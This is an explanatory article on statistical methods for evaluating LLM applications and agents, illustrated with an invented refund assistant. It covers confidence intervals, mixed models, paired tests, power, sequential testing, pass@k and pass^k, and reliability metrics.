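Whether the error should include B depends on which kind of accuracy is being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds that can be confused when only a single score is reported. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions similar to those in the set.

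For benchmark accuracy, only the trials vary, so the standard error doesn't include the between-task variance, B. With 100 tasks and four trials each, it is √(W/400), or 2.0 points. For generalized accuracy it is 3.5 points, because another 100 tasks might have been easier or harder. The estimated pass rate is the same in both cases, but because the standard error is larger for generalized accuracy, two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without a significant difference on similar questions in general.

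The refund team needs the fixed-set figure to check whether a new version still handles its saved cases, and the wider figure to estimate how the assistant will treat next week's customers. However, the wider figure covers only requests similar to the tasks. If the engineers wrote tasks that are easier than real requests, the estimate will be too optimistic, and the error formula does not account for this.

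The report also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), which many other fields use but AI evaluators rarely do. A simple GLMM for the refund assistant would be

log[p/(1 − p)] = a + b

Here p is the chance of passing a particular task, a is the assistant's overall ability and b describes how easy that task is. Modelling the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], keeps p between 0 and 1. If a is 2.3, the assistant passes a task of average difficulty (b = 0) about 91% of the time and a hard one (b = −2.3) half the time. The analyst assumes the b values come from a common distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates how widely they vary instead of estimating each b in isolation. A similar approach works for clusters. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), for example, re-examines GSM-Symbolic with a GLMM that gives each template its own baseline difficulty.

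Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading LLMs on three benchmarks and analyzed the results with generalized linear mixed models. This gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to simple averages, but with narrower intervals, and separated variation between questions from variation across repeated answers to the same question. A group of the LLMs averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. Scores varied more from question to question on the table set, but the LLMs answered each table question more consistently. By Miller's formula, extra trials would therefore improve precision more on the fallacy set, while new questions would improve it more on the table set.

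On GPQA Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. According to NIST's summary of the report, people and models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be wrong. A refund team that sorted its tasks into "easy" and "hard" by intuition might also find that its labels are only weakly related to the estimated difficulties.

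### Bayesian models with several levels

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian counterpart and accompanying software from the UK AI Security Institute. Its models can include several levels at once, such as trials within tasks, tasks within subjects, and subjects within a whole evaluation. The researchers designed the system partly for costly agent tests that yield fewer than 20 results each.

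Such models make small groups usable through partial pooling, in which each group's estimate also draws on data from the others. In an invented example, three of six gift card conversations failed, while other kinds of request have failure rates of around 10%. The raw figure of 50% rests on very little data. If the evidence from the other groups counts as 20 conversations with two failures, the pooled estimate is (3 + 2)/(6 + 20), or 19%. With 30 failures in 60 gift card conversations, it would be (30 + 2)/(60 + 20), or 40%, because the group's own data would count for more. A full model uses how much the groups differ to estimate how much weight to give the other groups.

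The gain largely disappears with plenty of data. Luettgau and colleagues analysed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and estimated 47%, with a 95% interval of 44% to 49%. The conventional 95% interval is nearly the same, at about 44% to 50%. They describe the conventional error bars as much narrower and misleading, but those bars show only one standard error each way.

The overall score depends on how the two subjects, coding and reasoning, are weighted. The model scored 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions, and the average of all its answers in both subjects is about 78%. HiBayES instead puts the overall score midway between the two subjects, which is sensible if they matter equally. A refund team that wants to predict next week's failures should weight each kind of request by how often customers make it.

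### Do the extra assumptions make matters worse?

A more complex model makes more assumptions that could be wrong. GLMMs usually assume that task difficulties follow a normal distribution, but the refund assistant might handle most tasks easily and fail a small group almost every time, which would give the distribution two peaks. *Random Effects Misspecification and its Consequences for Prediction in Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2024) studies this kind of mismatch and describes it as a real possibility because nobody observes the difficulties directly. Bayesian models also need priors, and two analysts may choose different ones.

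Luettgau and colleagues reply that their assumptions are explicit, so others can criticise them. They recommend simulating scores from the priors before fitting the model, to check whether the scores are plausible. NIST adds that GLMMs provide some ways to check their assumptions, and that a failed check can reveal a problem with the benchmark. Bowyer and colleagues tested their uniform prior on models that were mostly good or mostly bad, and found that its coverage was generally no worse than the normal method's.

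Simple methods also make assumptions. The ordinary standard error assumes that cases are independent, and Qiu's results show how badly that assumption can fail. A multilevel model states its assumptions explicitly, but they can still be wrong, and a team without a statistician may not notice that the model fits poorly. For one pass rate from a random sample of conversations, Wilson's interval is enough. A multilevel model is more useful when there are many small groups or repeated trials, and the team should then compare its estimates with the simple averages. If they differ a lot, the team should find out why before relying on either.

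### Failures that nobody has seen

None of these methods gives much information about a failure that never appears in the data, but its absence still puts an upper limit on its rate. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

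| Conversations without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Weekly failures at that rate (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.1 |

After 1,000 clean conversations, the refund assistant could still be making 30 severe errors a week. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 clean conversations, or 30 weeks of the shop's entire traffic. Reading them at 36 seconds each would take 3,000 hours. An automatic grader would be faster, but every failure it missed would weaken the result. If the team found one real failure, it would need about 474,000 conversations in total. If it changed the model or prompt, it would have to start again unless it could argue that the old evidence still applied.

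Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testing until the first failure would take about 1.1 million years on average with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

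Butler and Finelli also examined whether repairing each fault as it appears would help, since engineers could then extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

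Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art. They thought it was more often harder to show that a product meets such a requirement than to build one that does. A clean record proves little under a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely before testing. After 1,000 clean conversations, the probability that the next 1,000 will also be clean is 1,001/2,001, or about one half.

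A refund assistant can be less reliable than a flight control system. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing can be feasible for systems that receive few inputs and run quickly in tests. A team can show by sampling that a failure affects fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000. For much rarer and more expensive failures, the team needs protection that doesn't depend on sampling, such as the refund tool's $200 limit.

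### Forecasting rare behaviour

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each request by estimating its probability of causing a failure, even when no failure has yet occurred. They call this the elicitation probability. A few requests with unusually high probabilities often account for most of the risk, so they study how the highest probability grows as the number of requests increases.

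They found that −ln p, where p is the highest failure probability among the requests, tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst of 100 refund requests has a 0.1% chance of wrongful approval and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance, so −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Another fall of one third gives 3.07, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 requests is about 4.6%.

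The researchers tested the method on attempts to get dangerous information from Anthropic's models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the settings in which they forecast the worst query's risk, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which is easier to compute than the probability of any harmful reply. The forecasts rely on only the ten highest values in the sample, so a different sample can change them. They also assume that future requests resemble those in the test.

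Estimating a very small probability for a single request takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered once at temperature zero. Across 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

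To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, an established method for rare events. They sampled from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to produce a particular failing answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Calculating the weights requires both models' probabilities, which a team using a commercial model may not have.

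They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change a request's probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording of a refund request may therefore not hold for the next customer's wording, and a team would have to estimate the probability for many wordings before making a forecast.

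## How can a team tell whether a change helped?

In this invented example, an engineer rewrites the refund assistant's prompt to reduce wrongful approvals. The team runs both versions on 200 saved cases, each with an agreed standard for passing. The old version passes 182 (91%) and the new one passes 190 (95%). The new prompt may be better, or the difference may be due to chance.

### Why both versions should run on the same cases

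Wilson's 95% intervals for the two pass rates run from 86% to 94% and from 91% to 97%. Their overlap doesn't show that the versions are equally good. The usual standard is a p-value below 0.05, where the p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the versions were equal. Two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, according to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, so requiring the intervals not to overlap is much too strict.

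The bars also ignore which cases each version passed. Some requests are hard for any version, and they lower both scores. Comparing the versions case by case removes this shared difficulty. Miller gives the variance of the difference as

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)]/n

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the two versions tend to pass and fail the same cases. If each version ran on its own random cases, there would be no covariance to subtract. For the refund assistant, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.5 points to 2.0. An unpaired comparison would need about 65% more cases per version to be as precise.

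The two refund versions' results correlate at about 0.4. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular evals, so pairing usually improves precision without adding test cases.

### McNemar's test

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 178 | 4 |
| Old version fails | 12 | 6 |

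The versions agree on 184 cases, which give no evidence about which version is better. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the other 16. If the versions were equally good, each of these cases would be as likely to be a new failure as a fix, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of four or fewer heads in 16 tosses is 2,517/65,536, or 3.8%. Doubling this to allow for a difference in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.08. An unpaired test comparing 182 passes with 190 gives about 0.12.

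Neither result passes the 0.05 threshold, but a common approximation to McNemar's test does. It divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum, here 8/√16 = 2, which gives a p-value of 0.046. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found the same disagreement on a public leaderboard, where for one pair of models the approximation gave 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054. The team should choose its test before seeing the results and avoid basing a decision on such a small difference. A 95% interval for the refund assistant's gain, which runs from roughly 0 to 8 points, is more informative than either p-value.

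### Power and the smallest detectable difference

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For a paired comparison, the number of cases needed is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

Here δ is the gain the team wants to detect and σ² is the variance of the case-by-case difference. The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. The refund versions disagree on 8% of cases, so for a 4-point gain σ² is 0.08 − 0.04², or 0.0784. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.0784/0.0016, about 384 cases. With 200 cases, the team had about an even chance of detecting a 4-point gain.

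Solving the formula for δ gives the smallest difference the team can detect 80% of the time, which is about 5.5 points with 200 cases. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out, this figure depends on how often the two versions disagree. It would be about 9 points if they disagreed on 20% of cases. The same gain is therefore easier to detect after a small prompt edit than after a change of model.

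Repeated trials help when much of the disagreement comes from sampling. In Miller's example with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. McNemar's test needs a single pass or fail from each version on each question, so with repeated trials the team instead analyses the difference between the two versions' average scores on each question.

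Clusters can have a much larger effect. Kotawala estimated that comparing one pair of models on MMLU-Pro would take 432 questions, but 13,621 after allowing for the benchmark's 14 subjects, because the gap between the models came largely from particular subjects. Even without that correction, 11 of 40 comparisons between open models on another leaderboard had too few questions for 80% power. Those 11 included every comparison with a gap of 2 points or less and none with a gap above 5 points.

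### A benchmark that was too small for the decision

Basedash, whose chat agent answers questions about a company's data by writing database queries, met this problem when a new model came out that cost 70% less than its default. The new model scored 55.9% on the company's benchmark, against 63.1% for the old one. The team then calculated that the benchmark's smallest detectable difference was about 10 points, so it couldn't reliably detect a 7-point regression. Most of the changes the team ships move the score by only 1 to 3 points.

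The team rewrote its comparison software to subtract the application's old average score on each question from its new one. The software treats questions that share test data as one cluster, then resamples clusters and trials 10,000 times to get a 95% interval. It does not compare two runs if their questions, test data or grading models differ.

Running 12 trials per question also revealed errors in the grading. One question asked whether a customer had broken a discount policy, and the right answer was no. A rule rejected any answer that contained the policy's ID, so "DISC-ENT-04 is not violated" failed every time for every model.

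In the new analysis, the cheaper model was 7.3 points behind, with an interval from 0.2 to 14.6 points, and Basedash kept its old model. The interval's half-width of about 7.2 points implies a standard error of 3.7 points and a smallest detectable difference of about 10 points, so another run of the improved benchmark could easily miss a 7-point regression.

### No worse by more than a set margin

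Basedash switched to a model 22% cheaper than its default after the software reported "no reliable change". That result can mean that two models perform alike, or that the test was too small to tell them apart. In one experiment in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a change of wording appeared to improve results by 27.6 points, but the smallest detectable difference was 34.9 points. The experiment could therefore neither establish a 27.6-point improvement nor rule it out.

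A team moving to a cheaper model needs evidence that any drop in quality is small enough to accept, which statisticians call non-inferiority. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing a margin, the largest acceptable loss, before running the test. The cheaper model passes if the entire 95% interval for the difference (its score minus the current model's) lies above minus the margin.

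Suppose the refund team accepts a loss of up to 2 points, or 200 more failed conversations a week. These invented results show how the two questions differ:

| 95% interval, new model minus old | Significant difference? | No worse by more than 2 points? |
|---|---|---|
| −5.2 to +3.2 points | No | Not shown |
| −1.5 to +0.9 points | No | Yes |
| −1.8 to −0.2 points | Yes, the new model is worse | Yes |

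The team would get the top interval if the cheaper model fixed 8 of the 200 cases and broke 10. McNemar's test finds no significant difference (p = 0.81), but the new model could still be causing 520 more failures a week. If the two models were equally good and disagreed on 9% of cases, the team would need about 1,760 cases for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. The bottom interval shows a loss that is real but acceptable at the new price.

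Patodiya (2026), in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, compared a coding model of 3 billion parameters with a heavily compressed one of 7 billion. The smaller model solved 366 of 542 tasks and the larger one 363. Each solved more than 40 tasks that the other failed, and McNemar's test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.84). The larger model used about twice as much energy per solved task. On a 90% interval, the smaller model was at most 2.4 percentage points behind. Patodiya accepted a deficit of up to 3 points, so the result supports choosing the smaller model. But Patodiya set that margin after seeing the data, and the result would have been inconclusive with a margin of 2 points.

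The right margin depends on the harm. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set a margin of 2 points in advance for its main comparisons, but recommends a smaller one where a wrong action is much worse than a human review. The refund team might accept a margin of 2 points on tone but only a much smaller one on wrongful payments. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) likewise evaluated correctness, refusals and style when Verint replaced the model in a question-answering product with 5.3 million interactions a month.

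### New failures behind a better average

The refund team's new prompt fixed 12 cases but broke 4. If all 4 involve gift cards, the team may not want to release the prompt. Xu and Wu (2026) measured this kind of change across three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They asked each model 900 benchmark questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the change remained significant after a correction for testing many questions.

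All nine comparisons (three pairs of models on three benchmarks) contained both reliable gains and reliable losses. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 on an instruction-following benchmark, but it did reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions and reliably better on 11.3%. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, the same procedure found no false changes. They chose benchmarks on which the models often gave inconsistent results, so these percentages may not apply to a product's ordinary traffic.

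A single run doesn't reliably show which cases have changed. When Xu and Wu drew one answer per model at random, 175 questions across the nine comparisons appeared to go from right to wrong. Only 87 of these were reliable regressions, and another 105 reliable regressions showed no change in that draw. The refund team should rerun its 4 new failures many times on both versions before an engineer tries to fix them.

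The grading rule can also determine whether a new version looks worse. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on the instruction-following benchmark under strict grading, but only 0.04 points below when the grader ignored small differences in format. The strict score matters more if conventional code has to parse the model's output.

### Many prompts and many metrics

If a change has no effect, a test with a 0.05 threshold will still give a significant result about 5% of the time. A team that independently tests 20 such changes has a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95²⁰). Checking one change on 20 metrics also raises the chance of a false positive.

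The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with a threshold of 0.05 and 20 tests, each result needs a p-value below 0.0025. Holm's method sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and finds more real differences. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits a team looking for ideas to test again.

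These corrections increase the number of test cases needed. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons roughly doubles it. A team can avoid much of this increase by naming one main metric in advance and using the others only to suggest further tests. Basedash released a prompt even though its overall gain was uncertain (3.6 points, with an interval from −2.4 to +12.0), because two kinds of failure it had targeted improved by 45 and 22 points. This evidence is more convincing because Basedash chose those targets beforehand, but Basedash gives no intervals for the two gains.

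Picking the best of many prompts also inflates the winner's score, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose 16 refund prompts are all equally good, and any two disagree on 8% of the 200 cases. The part of each score due to luck specific to that prompt has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The best of 16 such scores is on average 1.77 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will seem about 2.5 points better than it is.

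*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimated how much noise alone would raise the best candidate's score in two automatic prompt optimizers. The typical gain would be 2.6 points for the best of 9 candidates on 100 questions, and 6.2 points for the best of 20 on 50 questions. In one run, an edit raised the score used for selection by 0.8 points but lowered the test score by 6.2.

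Reusing the same cases through many rounds makes the problem worse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better. The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high when the loop used 16 cases, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256.

As with an LLM judge's test set, a team can correct for this by scoring the original and the winner on fresh cases. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh cases removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Fresh cases correct the reported gain but don't help the search find better instructions. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't produce better final instructions either, compared with keeping whichever version scored highest.

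### Peeking at the results

Looking at the results repeatedly also creates false gains. If the refund team checks the p-value up to five times, once after every 40 cases, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, a prompt that makes no difference has about a 14% chance of passing.

A team can plan to check results before a test ends if it uses a stricter threshold for the early checks. With one check halfway and another at the end, the O'Brien–Fleming method requires a p-value below about 0.005 at the first and 0.048 at the second. A very strong result can therefore end the test early, while the final threshold stays close to the usual 0.05. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of hidden biases in LLM decisions, combined this method with McNemar's test and a Bonferroni correction for the many concepts it tested.

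Always-valid methods let the team look as often as it likes and stop at any time. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them as a bet against the claim that there is no difference, in a game that is fair if the claim is true. One rule that Hu and Tang tested works like this:

1. Start with $1 of imaginary money.
2. Whenever the two versions disagree on a case, bet half the money that the new version is the one that passed. A fix multiplies the money by 1.5 and a new failure multiplies it by 0.5.
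3. Accept the new version if the money ever reaches $20.

If fixes and new failures are equally likely, the bettor gains nothing on average, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. This limits the risk of a false gain to 5%, however often the team checks the results. With 12 fixes and 4 new failures, the refund team would finish with 1.5¹² × 0.5⁴, or about $8.11, which is short of $20. The total might have passed $20 earlier, though, if enough of the fixes came first.

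The same idea gives always-valid intervals, called confidence sequences, which have at least a 95% chance of containing the true difference at all sample sizes simultaneously. They are wider than ordinary intervals. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that an always-valid test needed 2.15 times as many questions as a fixed-sample test. The fixed-sample test therefore needs fewer cases if the team can choose the number in advance and wait for them all.

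### Regression tests for agents

Stopping early matters most for agents, because each trial can be long and expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 trials per scenario. A regression check on 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a trial would then cost $25,000 to $75,000. To stop early when it can, Bhardwaj's system uses a sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It gives one of three verdicts (pass, fail or inconclusive).

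Wald's test compares two possible pass rates. Suppose the refund team wants to know whether the assistant still passes a scenario 95% of the time or has dropped to 85%. The team tracks a ratio that starts at 1 and rises with evidence of a regression. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 3, because failures are three times as likely at the lower pass rate (15% against 5%). Each pass multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. With error rates of 5% for false alarms and 10% for missed regressions, the team reports a regression if the ratio reaches 18 and accepts the new version if it falls to about 0.105. Three straight failures at the start would end the test, as would 21 straight passes. If the trials run out before the ratio reaches either threshold, the result is inconclusive.

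Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models on e-commerce, customer support and coding scenarios, and reports that the sequential test reduced the number of trials by 78%. The whole experiment cost $227, or about three cents a trial, so teams with small agents may not face the costs that motivated the system. Bhardwaj also claims savings of 100% for some checks, because they reuse recorded traces instead of making new model calls. But a team can't tell from old traces how a new prompt will behave, so it still has to run the new version.

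Bhardwaj's system can also summarise each trace as a set of numbers describing features such as the tools used, and test whether the pattern has changed. This test detected 86% of changes where pass/fail results detected none. But a changed pattern isn't necessarily a regression, so somebody has to read the traces to find out. For example, an assistant that starts checking the order before the policy may serve customers equally well.

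### Live A/B tests

In an A/B test, software randomly assigns each customer to the old or the new version, and the team compares the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a holiday rush affects both similarly. The software should assign customers, not conversations, so that a returning customer always gets the same version. Offline evals use saved conversations or simulated customers, so they can't show how real customers will respond to the new replies. In an A/B test, the refund shop could measure how many customers contact it again within a week, dispute a charge with their bank or buy something else.

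Each customer sees only one version, so the team can't pair results, which makes the comparison less precise. Suppose 10% of customers now contact the shop again, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9%. It needs about 13,500 conversations per version, and collecting them for both versions would take all the shop's traffic for nearly three weeks. Some outcomes take longer to appear. For example, a bank dispute may arrive a month after the conversation.

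The test also exposes customers to a version that may be worse. The team can limit the harm by giving the new version only 5% of the traffic, but the same test would then take nearly 14 weeks. The team should therefore use offline evals to catch the obvious failures before the test starts.

The team would also have to measure wrongful refunds in both groups. Customers have no reason to complain about a refund the policy doesn't allow, so the A/B test could otherwise favour the version that gives away the most money. Hu and Tang note that the winner's curse also applies here. If the shop releases only the changes that win their A/B tests, the measured gains will on average be larger than the real ones.

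## Will the application succeed every time on the same task?

An average success rate doesn't show whether a particular request succeeds every time. Two customers may send the refund assistant the same message about the same kind of order, and one may get a refund while the other gets a refusal.

### pass@k and pass^k

Engineers use two measures for repeated trials at a task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

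pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A task that succeeds 75% of the time has a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 42%.

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that have to be consistent. A coding tool can write ten versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. A refund assistant can't do this, because its first attempt may already have paid the customer. pass@k can also reveal a faulty task or grader. If a frontier model fails all 100 attempts at a task, Anthropic advises checking both first.

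A team can estimate both measures by counting. Suppose the refund assistant passes 6 of 10 recorded trials at one task. There are 120 ways to choose 3 of the 10 trials. Of these sets, 20 contain only passes and 4 contain only failures, so the estimates are 20/120, or 17%, for pass^3 and 1 − 4/120, or 97%, for pass@3. With c successes in n trials, the general formulas are

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

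pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The team then averages the results over all its tasks.

Putting the observed 60% into p³ would give 22%. This estimate is too high on average, because a lucky sample raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. The counting method is right on average, but it needs at least k trials per task. With exactly k trials, each task's estimate can only be 0% or 100%, so it helps to run more than k.

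### The case against pass@k

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (January 2026) that a large enough k makes almost anything look good. Rolling one particular number on a 20-sided die has a pass@100 of 99.4%, although it succeeds only 5% of the time. He argues that people don't forgive an agent nine failures just because the tenth attempt worked. Their jobs also tend to have several steps, all of which have to succeed.

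Brooker accepts pass@k where the tasks are simple, the evaluator is reliable and no person is involved in the attempts. The reliable evaluator matters most, because a success among ten attempts is useless unless the evaluator can identify it. A coding tool with good tests has such an evaluator, but a tool that writes ten legal summaries probably doesn't.

### Why the average doesn't give pass^k

These three invented assistants all succeed in 75% of trials:

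| How the tasks behave | pass^3 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 75% of the time | 42% | 6% |
| Half always succeed, half succeed half the time | 56% | 50% |
| Three quarters always succeed, the rest never do | 75% | 75% |

In the middle row, half the tasks contribute 1 and the other half contribute 0.5³, or 0.125, which averages to 56%. Cubing the average success rate gives the right pass^3 only if every task is equally hard; otherwise the result is too low. Across a set of tasks, pass^k can't fall below the share of tasks on which the application always succeeds, although Anthropic's article describes it as falling to 0% by the tenth trial.

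Cubing the average gives the chance that three different requests, drawn at random from these tasks, all succeed, which is 42% for any of the assistants. pass^3 is the chance that the same request succeeds all three times it is made.

Sierra, which developed τ-bench in 2024, reported that in early tests, agents based on models such as GPT-4 succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and on about 25% when they had to succeed in all eight attempts. If the agents had succeeded half the time on every task, the second figure would have been 0.4%. Newer models still often fail to repeat their successes. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* covers 18 models on unpublished business tasks, and GPT-5.5 had the best pass^5, at 52%.

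### Where to look for unstable tasks

In this invented example, the refund team runs 40 tasks ten times each. The assistant passes 30 tasks every time, passes 8 tasks six times out of ten, and never passes the other 2. Its average pass rate is 87%, and its pass^3, the estimated chance of passing the same task in all of three runs, is 78%. Fixing the 8 unstable tasks would raise the average by 8 points and pass^3 by 17. Fixing the 2 that always fail would raise both by 5.

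The team should therefore list each task's pass rate and examine the tasks with mixed results. For each of these, an engineer can compare a passing trace with a failing one and find the first step where they differ. For example, the assistant may have looked up the delivery date in one run and guessed it in the other. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes a similar recommendation, since the variance within each task shows whether the team needs a targeted repair or a more general improvement.

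Running a task only a few times can leave instability undetected. An application that succeeds on a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five trials out of five, and a 35% chance of passing ten out of ten.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues treat repeated success as one part of a broader idea of reliability, which they base on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They define twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, in four dimensions:

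| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way on repeated runs? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
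| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over the tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. In an example from the paper's appendix, an airline agent approves the same refund request in three of five attempts. If approval is correct, p is 0.6 and the score is (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. Four approvals in five would score 0.36. In an early version of the paper, every task with mixed results scored zero. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, that version's formula overestimated the variance, and four readers reported the mistake.

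The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. They report running each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it, so that the remaining variation came from causes such as rounding.

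They then changed the conditions. GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. Software made tool calls fail, renamed data fields and changed date and time formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also judged from the traces whether the agent had broken any rules.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Averaged over the two benchmarks, the agents' accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Overall reliability is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

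The results in Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* illustrate the pattern.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | GPT-5.2 (2025) | GPT-5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
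| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

These scores exactly fit three runs of 26 tasks, but not five complete runs. GPT-5.5's accuracy matches 62 successes in 78 attempts, and its outcome consistency matches mixed results on 5 tasks. The same arithmetic gives mixed results on 6 tasks for GPT-5.2 and 7 for Claude 3 Haiku. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy almost quadrupled while the number of tasks with mixed results fell by two, a drop that chance could easily explain. GPT-5.5 must have passed either 18 or 19 tasks in all three runs, a pass^3 of about 70%, whereas cubing its accuracy would have given 50%.

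Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from the metrics, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. In Princeton University's *Benchmark* results for GAIA, the least accurate agent answered 12.9% of questions correctly and scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, level with the best agents. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect score for rewording likewise means only that rewording didn't lower its poor accuracy. Weak agents therefore start with fairly high reliability scores, which leaves less room for improvement.

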